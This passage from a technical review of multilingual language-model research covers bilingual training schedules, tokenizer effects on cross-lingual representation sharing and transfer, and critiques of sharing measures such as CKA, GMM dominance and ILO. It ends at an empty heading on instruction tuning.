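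The bilingual models did about as well in English as the models trained on 50 million English words, and also learned the other language. It made little difference whether each parent spoke one language or both, or whether the languages alternated within a conversation. The results were similar with smaller models and with 29 million words of real conversations from CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of children and their caregivers.

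These results are stronger evidence against severe confusion than against mild interference. The tests would probably miss mild interference, because even doubling the amount of English had little effect. On the CHILDES data, grammar accuracy was 72.1% with half of the English, 73.3% with half of the English plus Spanish, and 74.9% with all of the English, with standard deviations of about 1.5 points.

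Zeng, Feng and Frank also replaced the Spanish text with the same words in random order, and English performance didn't change. Replacing it with random characters did no major harm either, as long as the tokenizer stayed the same. So at this scale, adding Spanish neither helped nor hurt English noticeably, and it made no difference whether the added text was real language. *Double Trouble* lacks such a control. If English concepts shifted just as much when the added text was shuffled, learning a second language could not be the cause of the shift.

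### Learning the second language later

A second language is usually harder to learn after childhood. Adults who move abroad rarely forget their first language completely, but young children who lose contact with theirs can. Psychologists call this the critical period and disagree about whether it comes from the brain maturing or from learning itself.

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in the small decoder model GPT-2 and the encoder model RoBERTa. They paired English with German or Finnish, using 600 million tokens of each language and six passes through the text. The table shows the results for four schedules.

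| Schedule | Second language at the end | First language at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both languages from the start | Slightly worse than when it came later | Kept |
| First language, then only the second | As good as or better than learning both from the start | Almost entirely forgotten |
| First language, then both | Worse than with the second alone in GPT-2, better in RoBERTa | Kept |
| First language, then only the second, with large changes to important weights penalised | Much worse | Partly kept |

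Without the penalty, the models behaved unlike people in both respects. They learned a second language well even when it was introduced late, and they forgot the first once training on it stopped. Training for 48 passes instead of six did not prevent this forgetting.

Constantinescu and colleagues gave their English-only model a second English dataset so that its total amount of training matched that of the bilingual models. It did best in English, but it had twice as much English text, so this result doesn't show that bilingual training is harmful.

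The penalty in the last row is a method called elastic weight consolidation. After the model has learned its first language, the researchers add a term to the loss on the second:

Loss = *L*₂ + λ Σᵢ *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ\*)²

Here *L*₂ is the loss on the second language, *w*ᵢ\* is the value of weight *i* after the first language, and *F*ᵢ estimates how much the first language depends on that weight. A larger λ makes the model less plastic, or harder to change. Constantinescu and colleagues chose λ so that the two languages ended at roughly the same level, so the balance itself is not a finding. But reducing plasticity did produce both parts of the human pattern, less forgetting and worse learning of the late language. Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026) found in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* that the penalty hardly changed the internal vectors of a two-layer model, but they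 ran each condition only once.

Constantinescu's team restarted the learning rate when the second language began, which is standard practice but may have made the models artificially quick to adapt. The restart is unlikely to explain the forgetting, because the sequential B-GPT models also forgot their first language without one. Their learning rate fell steadily and was about half its peak when the second language began. The restart might still help explain why Constantinescu's models learned the second language so well.

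Zeng, Feng and Frank's bilingual models never stopped training on English, so their results are compatible with the forgetting that Constantinescu's team found, although they present the two as a contrast. The B-GPT models that continued training on both languages also kept the first. In Beetle, predictions of the first language worsened abruptly when English was introduced and then partly recovered, with larger disruptions for Chinese and Hindi than for Dutch and German. Models seem to keep a language as long as they continue to train on it, though adding another can worsen their predictions of it for a while.

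The studies agree less about the effect of similarity between languages. Among the B-GPT models trained on English first and then on English and a second language, those that added Dutch ended with the best English grammar, followed by those that added Spanish. Constantinescu's team trained models on one of ten other languages and then on English, and found that languages closer to English slightly improved predictions of English but had no consistent effect on grammar. Training on Java, a programming language, helped English grammar more than training on most human languages did.

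### What the results say about people

Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that a critical period is not an inevitable result of successful learning, because their models learned successfully without one. They say the results are consistent with a biological cause but give only weak evidence for it, because people may differ from these models in other ways. One could also object that the models never fully learned their first language, since their GPT-2 models scored about 75% on an English grammar test on which human agreement is 89%.

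Zeng, Feng and Frank write in their discussion that differences between monolingual and multilingual learners do not come from the statistics of the language they receive, but their final conclusion is only that multilingual input doesn't necessarily cause interference. The experiments support this narrower claim, because they show that one kind of learner can cope with such input, not that a child learns from it in the same way. The researchers note that their models learned from text, without voices, faces or any social setting, and that bilingual children may still differ from monolingual ones for other reasons.

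Arnett and colleagues want psychologists to reconsider what the asymmetry in human priming means, and propose experiments with people to test their explanation. Native English speakers fluent in another language would be the most informative participants, but they are harder to find. Mukherjee and colleagues warn against treating a shift associated with one language as a property of its speakers or their culture.

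Beetle comes closest to a direct comparison with people. Salhan and colleagues used their models to predict how long second-language readers of English looked at each word. Models that started English partway through training generally predicted this better than models trained on an even mix of the two languages from the start. The even-mix models had the best English grammar, but they had also trained on the most English. Salhan and colleagues describe their training schedules as only analogues of how people encounter a second language, because the models had no conversation partners, feedback or reasons to communicate.

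## How much of the sharing between languages is due to the tokenizer?

Developers fix a model's tokenizer before the first training step, so every checkpoint uses the same one. Languages that share many tokens therefore overlap before the model has learned anything. If the tokenizer splits a language's words into very small pieces, the model needs more processing to represent what a word means. Researchers have measured these effects by training models that differ only in how the tokenizer splits text or in which tokens the languages share.

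### One sentence in two scripts

The Arabic sentence أريد أن أشتري تذكرة قطار إلى طوكيو لو سمحت ("I want to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please") has nine words, but GPT-4's tokenizer splits it into 34 tokens, according to *LLM literacy series*, a set of teaching pages from the University of New Mexico. The English version takes about 12 tokens, one for each word and punctuation mark. A budget of 12,000 tokens would hold about 1,000 sentences like this in English but only about 350 in Arabic. GPT-5's tokenizer uses 19 tokens for the Arabic sentence, so the same budget would hold about 630.

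The difference in token counts comes from the tokenizer rather than anything about the language. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted tokens for 10,000 pieces of Hindi text written in both the native Devanagari script and Latin letters. The Latin version took 0.40 times as many tokens as the Devanagari version with GPT-4's tokenizer, 1.08 times as many with GPT-4o's, and 1.76 times as many with the tokenizer of Sarvam-1, a model built for Indian languages.

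These differences come from how tokenizers learn their vocabulary. A common method starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. If most of the text is English, most of the frequent pairs are English. Vocabulary allocation is the share of the vocabulary that goes to each language.

In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) varied the share of French in the training text of a 50,000-entry tokenizer. With no French, the tokenizer used about 1.8 times as many tokens for French sentences as for their English translations. With 25% French, the ratio fell to 1.17. Going from 25% to 75% saved only another 2.3% of the French tokens and added 3.8% to the English ones. A language needs a reasonable share of the vocabulary, but a larger share saves it few tokens and increases the number other languages need.

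### Thirty-nine models and seven tokenizers

For *Alignment without Transfer*, published in November 2026, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu trained 39 models with about a billion parameters each. The languages were English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Every tokenizer had the same vocabulary size, about 64,000 entries, but they differed in how many languages had to share it:

- One covered 419 languages, as in ATLAS, a large study of multilingual scaling, and left little room for any of the five.
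- One covered 20 languages.
- One covered only the five study languages, with samples adjusted so that each contributed about the same amount of content.
- Four covered two languages each, English and one partner.

The team trained four bilingual models with each type of tokenizer, using equal numbers of tokens in English and the partner language. The other 23 models were baselines, each trained on a single language. The bilingual models trained for 30 billion tokens, 23 billion of them at a constant learning rate, while some of the baselines stopped at 12 billion. All the models have 16 layers, and the team published their intermediate and final checkpoints.

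### Measuring alignment with MEXA

To compare the models' internal states for sentences with the same meaning, von Rad's team used a measure from *MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024). The researcher runs *n* English sentences and their translations through the model and computes one vector per sentence at a given layer. This vector is a weighted average over the sentence's tokens. Later tokens count for more because a decoder model processes each token using only the text up to that point. In a four-token sentence, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

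The researcher then computes *S*ᵢⱼ, the cosine similarity between English sentence *i* and foreign sentence *j*, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The score is the fraction of sentences that are closer to their own translation than to any other sentence, in both directions:

μ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ **1**[*S*ᵢᵢ > *S*ᵢⱼ and *S*ᵢᵢ > *S*ⱼᵢ for every *j* ≠ *i*]

The bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Here is an invented example with three sentences:

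| | German 1 | German 2 | German 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English 1 | **0.92** | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| English 2 | 0.88 | **0.91** | 0.75 |
| English 3 | 0.72 | 0.81 | **0.79** |

The first two sentences pass, since 0.92 and 0.91 are the highest values in their rows and columns. The third fails because English 3 is closer to German 2 (0.81) than to its own translation (0.79). The score is 2/3, or 0.67.

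A simple average of the similarities between translations would be misleading, because in many models almost any two sentences have similar vectors. Kargaran and colleagues found that in two 7-billion-parameter models, languages with high similarity between translations also tended to have high similarity between unrelated sentences (correlations of 0.92 and 0.91). MEXA instead depends only on which sentence is closest. With 100 sentences, a model with random vectors would score about 0.005.

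### Alignment moves to earlier layers

Tokenizers that covered fewer languages generally gave higher alignment, mainly in layers 0 to 8. For English and German, the alignment score first reached 0.90 at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer, and at layers 12, 11 and 10 with the 20-, five- and two-language tokenizers, respectively. Across the checkpoints, the advantage of the five-language tokenizer over the 419-language one appeared within the first 2 to 5 billion training tokens and lasted to the end of training.

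Alignment was already high in the later layers with both tokenizers, which may explain an apparent conflict with earlier work on encoder models. *Tokenization Impacts Multilingual Language Modeling* (Limisiewicz, Balhar and Mareček, 2023) treated the matching of translated sentences as unaffected by vocabulary allocation, but it looked only at the model's output layer.

Chinese was an exception to the general pattern, and its alignment fell slightly when the tokenizer covered two languages instead of five. Von Rad et al. suggest that a fairly small set of characters covers most Chinese text, so extra vocabulary goes to multi-character tokens that help less.

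The shift to earlier layers doesn't necessarily mean that the languages share more. A model has to combine the pieces of a word before it can represent the word's meaning, and with smaller pieces this probably takes more layers. The sentence vectors in the early layers would then be averages of word fragments, which are hard to match across languages. The team's other results fit this explanation. With the five-language tokenizer, the correct answers to factual questions appeared in earlier layers under the logit lens, and the model's output generally settled between 0.2 and 2 layers sooner.

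Cross-lingual consistency measures whether a model ranks the possible answers to a question in the same order in two languages. For German and French, it reached about 0.75 to 0.80 after 2 billion tokens and then hardly changed, although alignment and factual accuracy kept rising.

### Transfer hardly changes

If alignment helps languages learn from each other, the models with better tokenizers should gain more from a second language. *Alignment without Transfer* tests this by comparing a bilingual model with a single-language one after the same number of tokens *d* in the target language *t*:

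BTS(*d*) = [*L*ₜmono(*d*) − *L*ₜbi(*d*)] / *L*ₜmono(*d*)

BTS stands for bilingual transfer score, and *L* is the loss on held-out text. The researchers measured loss in bits per byte of text, because loss per token would depend on how long the tokens are. A positive score means that adding the other language improved predictions. They compared only checkpoints from the phase with a constant learning rate, so a cooldown can't have affected the result.

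The table shows the averages over the four language pairs at about 11 billion tokens in the target language, next to the alignment results for English and German.

| Languages the tokenizer covers | First layer with alignment of at least 0.90 (English–German) | Transfer from English to the partner | Transfer from the partner to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 419 | 13 | −0.19% | −2.76% |
| 20 | 12 | −0.69% | −3.08% |
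| 5 | 11 | −0.68% | −2.43% |
| 2 | 10 | −0.65% | −2.29% |

The choice of tokenizer had no statistically significant effect in either direction (*p* = 0.42 from English and 0.07 into English). Differences between the languages were much clearer. With every tokenizer, adding English helped French most, made little difference to German, and worsened predictions of Arabic and Chinese.

However, failing to detect an effect is weak evidence that there is none. For transfer from English, the confidence intervals extend about half a percentage point either side of each estimate, and the average transfer is only about −0.55%. The tokenizer could therefore change transfer by as much as the whole average without the test detecting it. Still, there is no sign that better allocation helps transfer from English, since the 419-language tokenizer had the best score. Transfer into English was slightly better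 with the two-language tokenizers, and more training runs might show that this difference is real.

The score also combines two opposing effects. Training on English text may improve the model's French, but the model then has to store two languages in the same number of weights. If a better tokenizer changed both effects by a similar amount, the score would stay about the same.

These results can be reconciled with those of Kargaran and colleagues, who found an average correlation of 0.90 between alignment with English and scores on reading and knowledge tests. They compared different languages within finished models, and a language with plenty of training text is likely to have both high alignment and high test scores, even if neither causes the other. Von Rad's team changed the alignment of the same language by changing its tokenizer, which is a more direct test of whether alignment affects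 scores.

### Do the languages store facts in the same neurons?

The team also looked for neurons that help the models recall facts. For each model, they used 461 to 697 facts that it recalled correctly in both languages and whose answers are spelled differently in the two. For each fact and language, they switched off the 100 neurons with the largest estimated contribution to the answer.

Suppose a bilingual model recalls a fact in French. Let *d*own be the drop in the log-probability of the French answer when the researchers switch off the neurons found with the French question, and *d*cross the drop when they switch off those found with the English question. Switching off neurons tied to a different fact also causes damage, *b*own or *b*cross, because some neurons help with factual recall in general. The causal ablation transfer rate (CTR) subtracts this general damage:

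CTR = (*d*cross − *b*cross) / (*d*own − *b*own)

If the English neurons lower the log-probability by 5, the French neurons by 7 and neurons for other facts by 4, the CTR is (5 − 4)/(7 − 4), or 0.33. A CTR of 1 means the English neurons matter as much for the French answer as the French neurons do.

The CTR was higher with the two-language tokenizers than with the 419-language tokenizer for French (0.56 versus 0.34) and Arabic (0.33 versus 0.10). It hardly changed for Chinese. For German it rose from 0.51 to 0.61, but the damage from both English and German neurons fell, and the ratio rose because the damage from German neurons fell more.

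In these experiments, switching off neurons for a different fact lowered the log-probability by 3 to 7, while switching off 100 random neurons lowered it by at most 0.02. Most of the neurons' effect may therefore have little to do with the particular fact, and the CTR describes only what remains. These experiments are still the study's best evidence that the tokenizer affects what languages share, because they change the model's internal states rather than compare them, and they don't depend on averaging word fragments in the early layers.

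### A better tokenizer also makes a better model

The same number of tokens covers 20% to 48% more text, depending on the language, with the five-language tokenizer than with the 419-language one. A model trained on more text usually predicts better, and better models may share more between languages regardless of their tokenizer.

Von Rad and colleagues first compared models after equal amounts of text. For Arabic, the advantage of the five-language tokenizer shrank from 0.034 to 0.028 bits per byte, so most of it did not come from the extra text. They then fitted a statistical model to 80 bilingual checkpoints:

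*y* = α + β log(allocation) + γ (quality)

Here *y* is the measure of interest, such as alignment, and α is a separate baseline for each language pair. The measures of quality include loss in the partner language and factual accuracy. The coefficient β estimates how vocabulary allocation affects *y* among models of equal quality.

After this adjustment, about three quarters of the effect on alignment remained, as did about half to two thirds of the effect on the CTR. The confidence intervals excluded zero in every version. But the 80 checkpoints come from only 16 training runs, and checkpoints from the same run are not independent. The researchers resampled individual checkpoints rather than whole runs, so their intervals are probably too narrow. They describe the analysis as a robustness check, not proof.

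A simpler comparison, between checkpoints with nearly equal factual accuracy, supports the same conclusion. The CTR for Arabic was still 0.12 higher with the five-language tokenizer than with the 419-language one. For German and French it was about 0.05 higher, and for Chinese there was no difference.

The researchers trained each configuration with only one random seed and at one size. The general pattern repeats across language pairs, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, but a single difference, such as the one between German layers 11 and 10, could easily depend on the seed. All five languages also have plenty of text, so the 419-language tokenizer reproduces one disadvantage of a low-resource language without the usual shortage of training data.

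English transferred less well to Arabic and Chinese even with the tokenizers that treated them fairly. The team concludes that poor tokenization doesn't explain why transfer is worse between languages with different scripts. But Arabic and Chinese also differ from English in grammar and vocabulary, and two same-script pairs and two different-script pairs are too few to separate these causes. Training the same models on Arabic in Latin letters would help separate them. Kargaran and colleagues' findings on finished models suggest that Latin letters alone are not enough to improve alignment. Llama 1 and Llama 3.1 aligned Arabic with English better in Arabic script, probably because their training data contained little Arabic in any other script.

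### What if two languages share no tokens?

A new tokenizer changes both the size of the pieces and which pieces two languages have in common, so von Rad's experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) kept the pieces the same and changed only which ones the languages shared. They split all the text with one tokenizer, which gives each token a number *x* below the vocabulary size *N*. In the second language, they replaced *x* with *x* + *N* for every token they did not want the languages to share.

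For example, English and Spanish both have the word "pie", which means "foot" in Spanish. Normally, both languages use the same token for it. After the renumbering, each language has its own token for it, and the model's input no longer shows that the two words are spelled the same.

The team trained 24 small models on 6.6 billion tokens each, with each model learning English and one of six other languages. The two languages shared either all their overlapping tokens, none of them, only those with similar meanings, or only those with different meanings. The team then fine-tuned the models in English to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested them on the same task in the other language. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

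| Second language | All tokens shared | Only similar meanings | Only different meanings | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

Without shared tokens, transfer almost disappeared, even though accuracy in English stayed at 75% or more. Surprisingly, shared tokens with different meanings also helped, though they might have confused the model. Tokens with similar meanings were more useful for Chinese and Arabic, where many of them were English words within the text. Tokens with similar meanings made up only about 10% to 20% of most of the text, much less than those with different meanings.

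In these small models, some alignment between the languages formed without shared tokens, but it was too weak for a task learned in one language to transfer to the other. Words with similar meanings had more similar internal vectors than words with different meanings, by 0.5 to 1.0 standard deviations without shared tokens and 1.3 to 2.5 when the languages shared everything. In five checkpoints from each run, this gap widened gradually with full sharing and changed little without it.

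Going from full sharing to none unavoidably enlarges the vocabulary, from about 108,000 tokens to 196,000 in the English–Spanish model, so each token's vector received fewer updates. This could explain some of the loss but hardly a drop to near chance, because the English results barely changed.

Earlier results on token overlap were mixed. In encoder models, Limisiewicz and colleagues found that it helped with sentence-level tasks and recognising names but hurt performance at labelling parts of speech and grammatical relations. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) varied overlap in Dutch–English models and compared them with bilingual readers, who find words easier when the two languages share both spelling and meaning. The models matched this pattern only when the languages shared tokens for such words but not for false friends, which look alike but differ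 in meaning. When the languages shared only tokens for names and punctuation, the models showed no effect of one language on the other.

### Alignment without transfer in a board game

Real languages differ in too many ways to control for them all, so *mOthello* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2024) uses artificial languages based on the board game Othello. Each language has its own tokens for the moves, and the same game can be written in any of them. Given a sequence of moves, the model predicts a legal next move in the same language.

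To measure alignment, the researchers trained a probe to reconstruct the board from the model's internal vectors in one language and tested it in another. With no shared tokens, the probe identified 53% of the squares correctly. When the languages shared a token for one move, accuracy rose to 82%, and with two shared moves it reached 97%. When one language split its moves into up to three tokens, two shared moves gave only 73%, and reaching 97% took four. Smaller tokens made alignment harder, as they did in von Rad's models.

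Two languages could also align through a third. The probe still reached 90% when the two shared no tokens with each other but each shared two with the third. In a model trained on many languages, English words in Chinese and Arabic text might similarly help connect Chinese with Arabic.

To test transfer, Hua's team first trained models only on games with the same three opening moves, which left room for improvement, and then fine-tuned them on more varied games in one language. The models got worse in the other language, even with eight shared tokens and high alignment. Transfer appeared only when the researchers changed the task so that the models predicted moves using the same set of output tokens for both languages.

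This may explain why the results on transfer differ. Kallini's models chose from the same three labels in every language, so what they learned about the task in English could apply directly to Spanish. Von Rad's transfer score depends on predicting the next token in each language, and better alignment in the middle of the model may not help with that last step. The game's languages are far simpler than real ones, with fewer than 180 tokens each, but the same explanation fits Körner's finding that a model can have usable shared meanings well before it can express them in every language.

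Experiments with the encoder XLM-R only partly support this. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) used translated sentences to increase the model's cross-lingual alignment, then trained it to classify sentences by topic in English and tested it in nine other languages. When they froze the model and trained only a simple classifier on top, sentence-level alignment raised accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points. When they trained the whole model, alignment changed accuracy by at most about one point, although the labels were the same in every language. The weight changes that improve alignment were often nearly at right angles to those that improve classification, so improving one did little to improve the other.

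Von Rad's published checkpoints would allow a similar test on decoder models. Researchers could fine-tune the bilingual models on an English classification task, once with the weights frozen and once without, and then test them in the partner language. If alignment helps only when the languages share their outputs, the models with better tokenizers should do better on this test, even though their transfer scores are no higher.

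## Can measures of sharing between languages be trusted?

MEXA is one of many scores for how much a model's languages have in common. Research teams developed most of these scores separately and tried each on one or two model families. When two scores disagree, it is hard to tell whether the models differ or one of the scores is flawed. Holmström and colleagues computed four of these scores on the same 21 base models, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. The models come from five families: BLOOM, Qwen3, SmolLM3, XGLM and OPT. XGLM's training text covers 30 languages, while OPT's is almost all English. The team also scored 59 checkpoints, 30 from BLOOM and 29 from SmolLM3. The test material was 1,012 sentences in ten languages.

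### What the four scores measure

| Measure | Question | Score of 0 | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA (centered kernel alignment) | Do sentences that lie close together in one language also lie close together in another? | The two sets of vectors have no common structure | They have the same shape, apart from rotation and overall size |
| ANC (average neuron-wise correlation) | Does each number in the vector rise and fall over the same sentences in both languages? | No number is correlated between the languages | Every number is perfectly correlated |
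| GMM dominance | Does a token's vector look more typical of another language than of its own? | No token does | Every token does |
| ILO (interlingual local overlap) | Do a token's nearest neighbours come from several other languages? | The languages lie apart | The languages mix everywhere |

GMM stands for Gaussian mixture model, which here describes each language as a cloud of points with its own centre and spread.

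Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, introduced ILO. In Holmström's version, the researcher takes 10,000 tokens per language and finds the five nearest neighbours of each. The bridge score *B* is the share of a language's tokens that have at least three other languages among those five. The reachability score *R* is the share of the other languages that turn up next to any of its tokens. ILO combines the two:

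ILO = 2*BR* / (*B* + *R*)

With so many tokens, *R* is probably close to 1 for most languages. An ILO of 0.40 would then mean that about a quarter of the tokens have such mixed neighbours.

Unlike MEXA, ILO doesn't measure whether the neighbours mean the same thing. If a model scattered the tokens of ten languages at random, about 93% of them would have at least three other languages among their five neighbours, and the ILO would be 0.97. A high score is therefore evidence of shared meaning only if the model's vectors are also useful, which is why the comparison with transfer matters.

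### How a narrow cone distorts the scores

In many language models, the internal vectors all point in roughly the same direction. This is called anisotropy, and researchers measure it as the average cosine similarity between random pairs of vectors. In the layers where Holmström's models shared most between languages, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.99.

*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traced the effect to a few oversized dimensions. For example, the invented vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, although their second numbers are opposite. If the second number carries the meaning, cosine similarity barely reflects the difference. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) found the same kind of distortion in 19 encoders and confirmed the cause by removing the oversized dimensions.

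CKA varied little, from 0.58 to 0.73 across all 21 models, and gave XGLM-4.5B the same 0.66 as the much weaker BLOOM-560M. Holmström and colleagues suggest that the common direction of the cone inflates it. But their formula first subtracts the average vector, which removes any offset that all the vectors share:

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

*X* and *Y* hold the sentence vectors of the two languages, one per row. A likelier cause is that directions with a large spread dominate all three products.

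Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, showed that CKA can badly understate how much languages share. They trained three encoder models that differed only in how they rescale their internal vectors. After fine-tuning in English, all three reached 72% on an inference test in French. In one of them, CKA fell to almost zero from the middle layer upward, even though a search for the nearest French sentence in those layers found the right translation more than half the time. They proposed replacing CKA with ANC, which gives every number in the vector equal weight so that a few large ones can't dominate.

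### Two dimensions out of thousands

GMM dominance fails in a different way. Before fitting the clouds, the researcher simplifies the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which they vary most, and keeps only enough directions to cover 98% of the variance. In every base model with high GMM dominance, this left two directions out of 1,024 to 5,120. Two is the minimum the procedure allows, so one may have been enough to cover 98%.

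Holmström's team trained probes to identify a token's language, using either the directions that PCA had kept or those it had discarded. In the layers with high GMM dominance, the probes did no better than chance on the kept directions but were right 96% to 99% of the time on the discarded ones. The information about language was still present in directions that the score leaves out, so the model had not merged its languages.

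The scores fit this explanation. If a plane contains no information about language, a token is equally likely to look most typical of any of the ten languages, so nine times out of ten it will look most typical of a language other than its own. That gives a GMM dominance of 0.90, which is what Qwen3-8B scored.

| Model | GMM dominance | ILO | CKA | ANC | Transfer | Directions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
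| BLOOM-560M | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 1,702 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 2 |

GMM dominance has the opposite error for XGLM. The model's variance is spread over more than a thousand directions, so the clouds are easy to tell apart and GMM dominance is almost zero, the same as for the English-centred OPT. But XGLM scores well above OPT on all the other measures except CKA, and it also transfers much better between languages.

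*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation for why so much variance collects in two directions. In the middle layers of many models, including BLOOM-1.7B, the vector for the first token of a text grows 1,000 to 10,000 times longer than normal. A vector 1,000 times as long as the others contributes about a million times as much to the total squared length, so one direction dominates. When the researchers removed the update that creates this vector in Llama-3-8B, the collapse into one direction disappeared. Holmström and colleagues did not test this explanation. A simple test would be to repeat the PCA without the first token of each sentence.

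The finding is also relevant to the dispute over whether models work in English. Bayazit and colleagues used a related Gaussian method and found less English in the middle layers than the logit lens had suggested. They take this to mean that the two methods pick up different aspects of the same vectors. The distribution of variance would be worth checking in the layers where the methods disagree most.

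ILO uses the whole vector, so it doesn't discard the information about language. Subtracting the average vector changed ILO by at most 0.01 in any base model, which rules out a shared offset as the source of the scores. The subtraction leaves the oversized directions in place, though, and they could still influence which tokens count as neighbours. They evidently don't determine the result, since XGLM-4.5B doesn't have the collapse and still has a higher ILO than any BLOOM model. A stricter check would remove the two largest directions and recompute ILO.

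### Which scores go with transfer?

Holmström's team fine-tuned each base model on English examples of five tasks, including reading comprehension and topic classification, and tested it in up to nine other languages. The transfer score is the average result in those languages. The table gives its rank correlation with each measure.

| Measure | All 21 models | Controlling for model size | Without OPT | Tasks with a significant correlation | *p* when shuffling within families |
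|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 5 of 5 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 |
| GMM dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 2 of 5 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0 of 5 | 0.93 |

For the last column, Holmström and colleagues shuffled the transfer scores among models of the same family 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled scores gave a correlation at least as strong as the real one. ANC fails this test, so its correlation may come entirely from differences between families. Only ILO passes every test, and they recommend it as the main measure, reported alongside the anisotropy.

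But the tests for size and family were separate, and the published scores suggest that ILO might not pass a test that accounts for both. In BLOOM, OPT and Qwen3, ILO always rises with model size, so it ranks each family's models in the same order as parameter count. The two rankings differ only in XGLM, where the largest model has the lowest ILO (0.24) and the best transfer. Parameter count has a rank correlation with transfer of at least 0.90 in all four families with several sizes, while ILO's is −0.10 in XGLM. So we have no evidence that ILO predicts transfer within a family better than size alone.

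Fine-tuning may explain the XGLM exception. It changed most models' ILO very little, with a median shift of 0.02, but raised the largest XGLM's by 0.18 to 0.29 on every task. The base model's low score evidently doesn't apply to the fine-tuned model that was tested.

Differences between families are hard to interpret too. Qwen3 trained on about 100 times as many tokens as BLOOM and 200 times as many as OPT. More training could both raise ILO and make a model better at every task in every language, and controlling for parameter count doesn't remove that effect. The transfer score can't separate transfer from general ability either, because it is plain accuracy in the other languages. A model that learned good French from French text will score well even if it transfers little from English.

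One analysis compares languages within each model. In 20 of the 21 models, languages with a higher ILO also had better transfer, with a median correlation of 0.68. Token overlap with English explained little of this relationship. The amount of training text in each language might explain more, but exact figures by language are public only for BLOOM.

A higher correlation doesn't guarantee a better measure. Wilie's released code computes ILO on one averaged vector per sentence. That version correlates slightly better with transfer (0.93), but subtracting the average vector changes it by up to 0.13, so anisotropy affects it much more.

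### Does sharing appear suddenly?

Holmström and colleagues conclude from their checkpoints that sharing emerges through "abrupt phase transitions". Their main example is BLOOM-1.1B, where GMM dominance rose from 0.13 at step 10,000 to 0.79 at step 100,000. The model's eight checkpoints come from steps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and then every 100,000 steps up to 600,000. Because there are none between steps 10,000 and 100,000, a steady rise of about 0.007 per thousand steps would produce the same two numbers as a sudden jump.

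Even with more closely spaced checkpoints, GMM dominance could make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose the share of variance in the two largest directions grows slowly from 95% to 99%. Until the share reaches 98%, PCA keeps more than two directions, and some of the extra ones may contain information about the language. At 98%, PCA keeps only two, and the score can rise sharply although the vectors have barely changed.

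The smallest BLOOM model seems to be an example of this. Holmström and colleagues report that BLOOM-560M never makes the transition, and they place a capacity threshold between 560 million and 1.1 billion parameters. At its peak layer, PCA needs 20 directions to cover 98% of the variance, but only two to cover 90%. A 90% cutoff would put the model among those that make the transition.

ILO shows no such threshold. Its peak in the five finished BLOOM models, from smallest to largest, is 0.25, 0.30, 0.32, 0.36 and 0.40. The paper's main text describes ILO as jumping in step with GMM dominance during BLOOM-1.1B's training, but the appendix describes its rise in BLOOM as more gradual. The appendix is safer to rely on, since the main text gives figures for the jump in GMM dominance but not in ILO.

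In the 3B and 7.1B BLOOM models, GMM dominance was already high in the middle layers at step 1,000, less than half a percent of the way through training. The models had probably not learned to share meanings between languages by then. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the oversized first-token vector and the collapse of variance appeared together in Pythia around step 1,000, so the early BLOOM scores may reflect the same change in geometry. CKA and ANC were also substantial in the middle layers from the first checkpoints, which Holmström and colleagues attribute to growing anisotropy rather than to sharing.

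SmolLM3's checkpoints don't show when the change happened, because GMM dominance was already 0.81 at the first one. Late in training, the zone of high scores grew from 22 layers to 30. Holmström and colleagues link this to the reasoning data in the third stage, but the learning rate started to fall at nearly the same time as that stage began.

The nine-language model that Körner's team saved 200 times during training is probably the best available material for this question. Computing ILO at each checkpoint would show whether neighbourhoods mix suddenly, and whether they mix before or after the model begins to translate.

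### Can instruction tuning create sharing?

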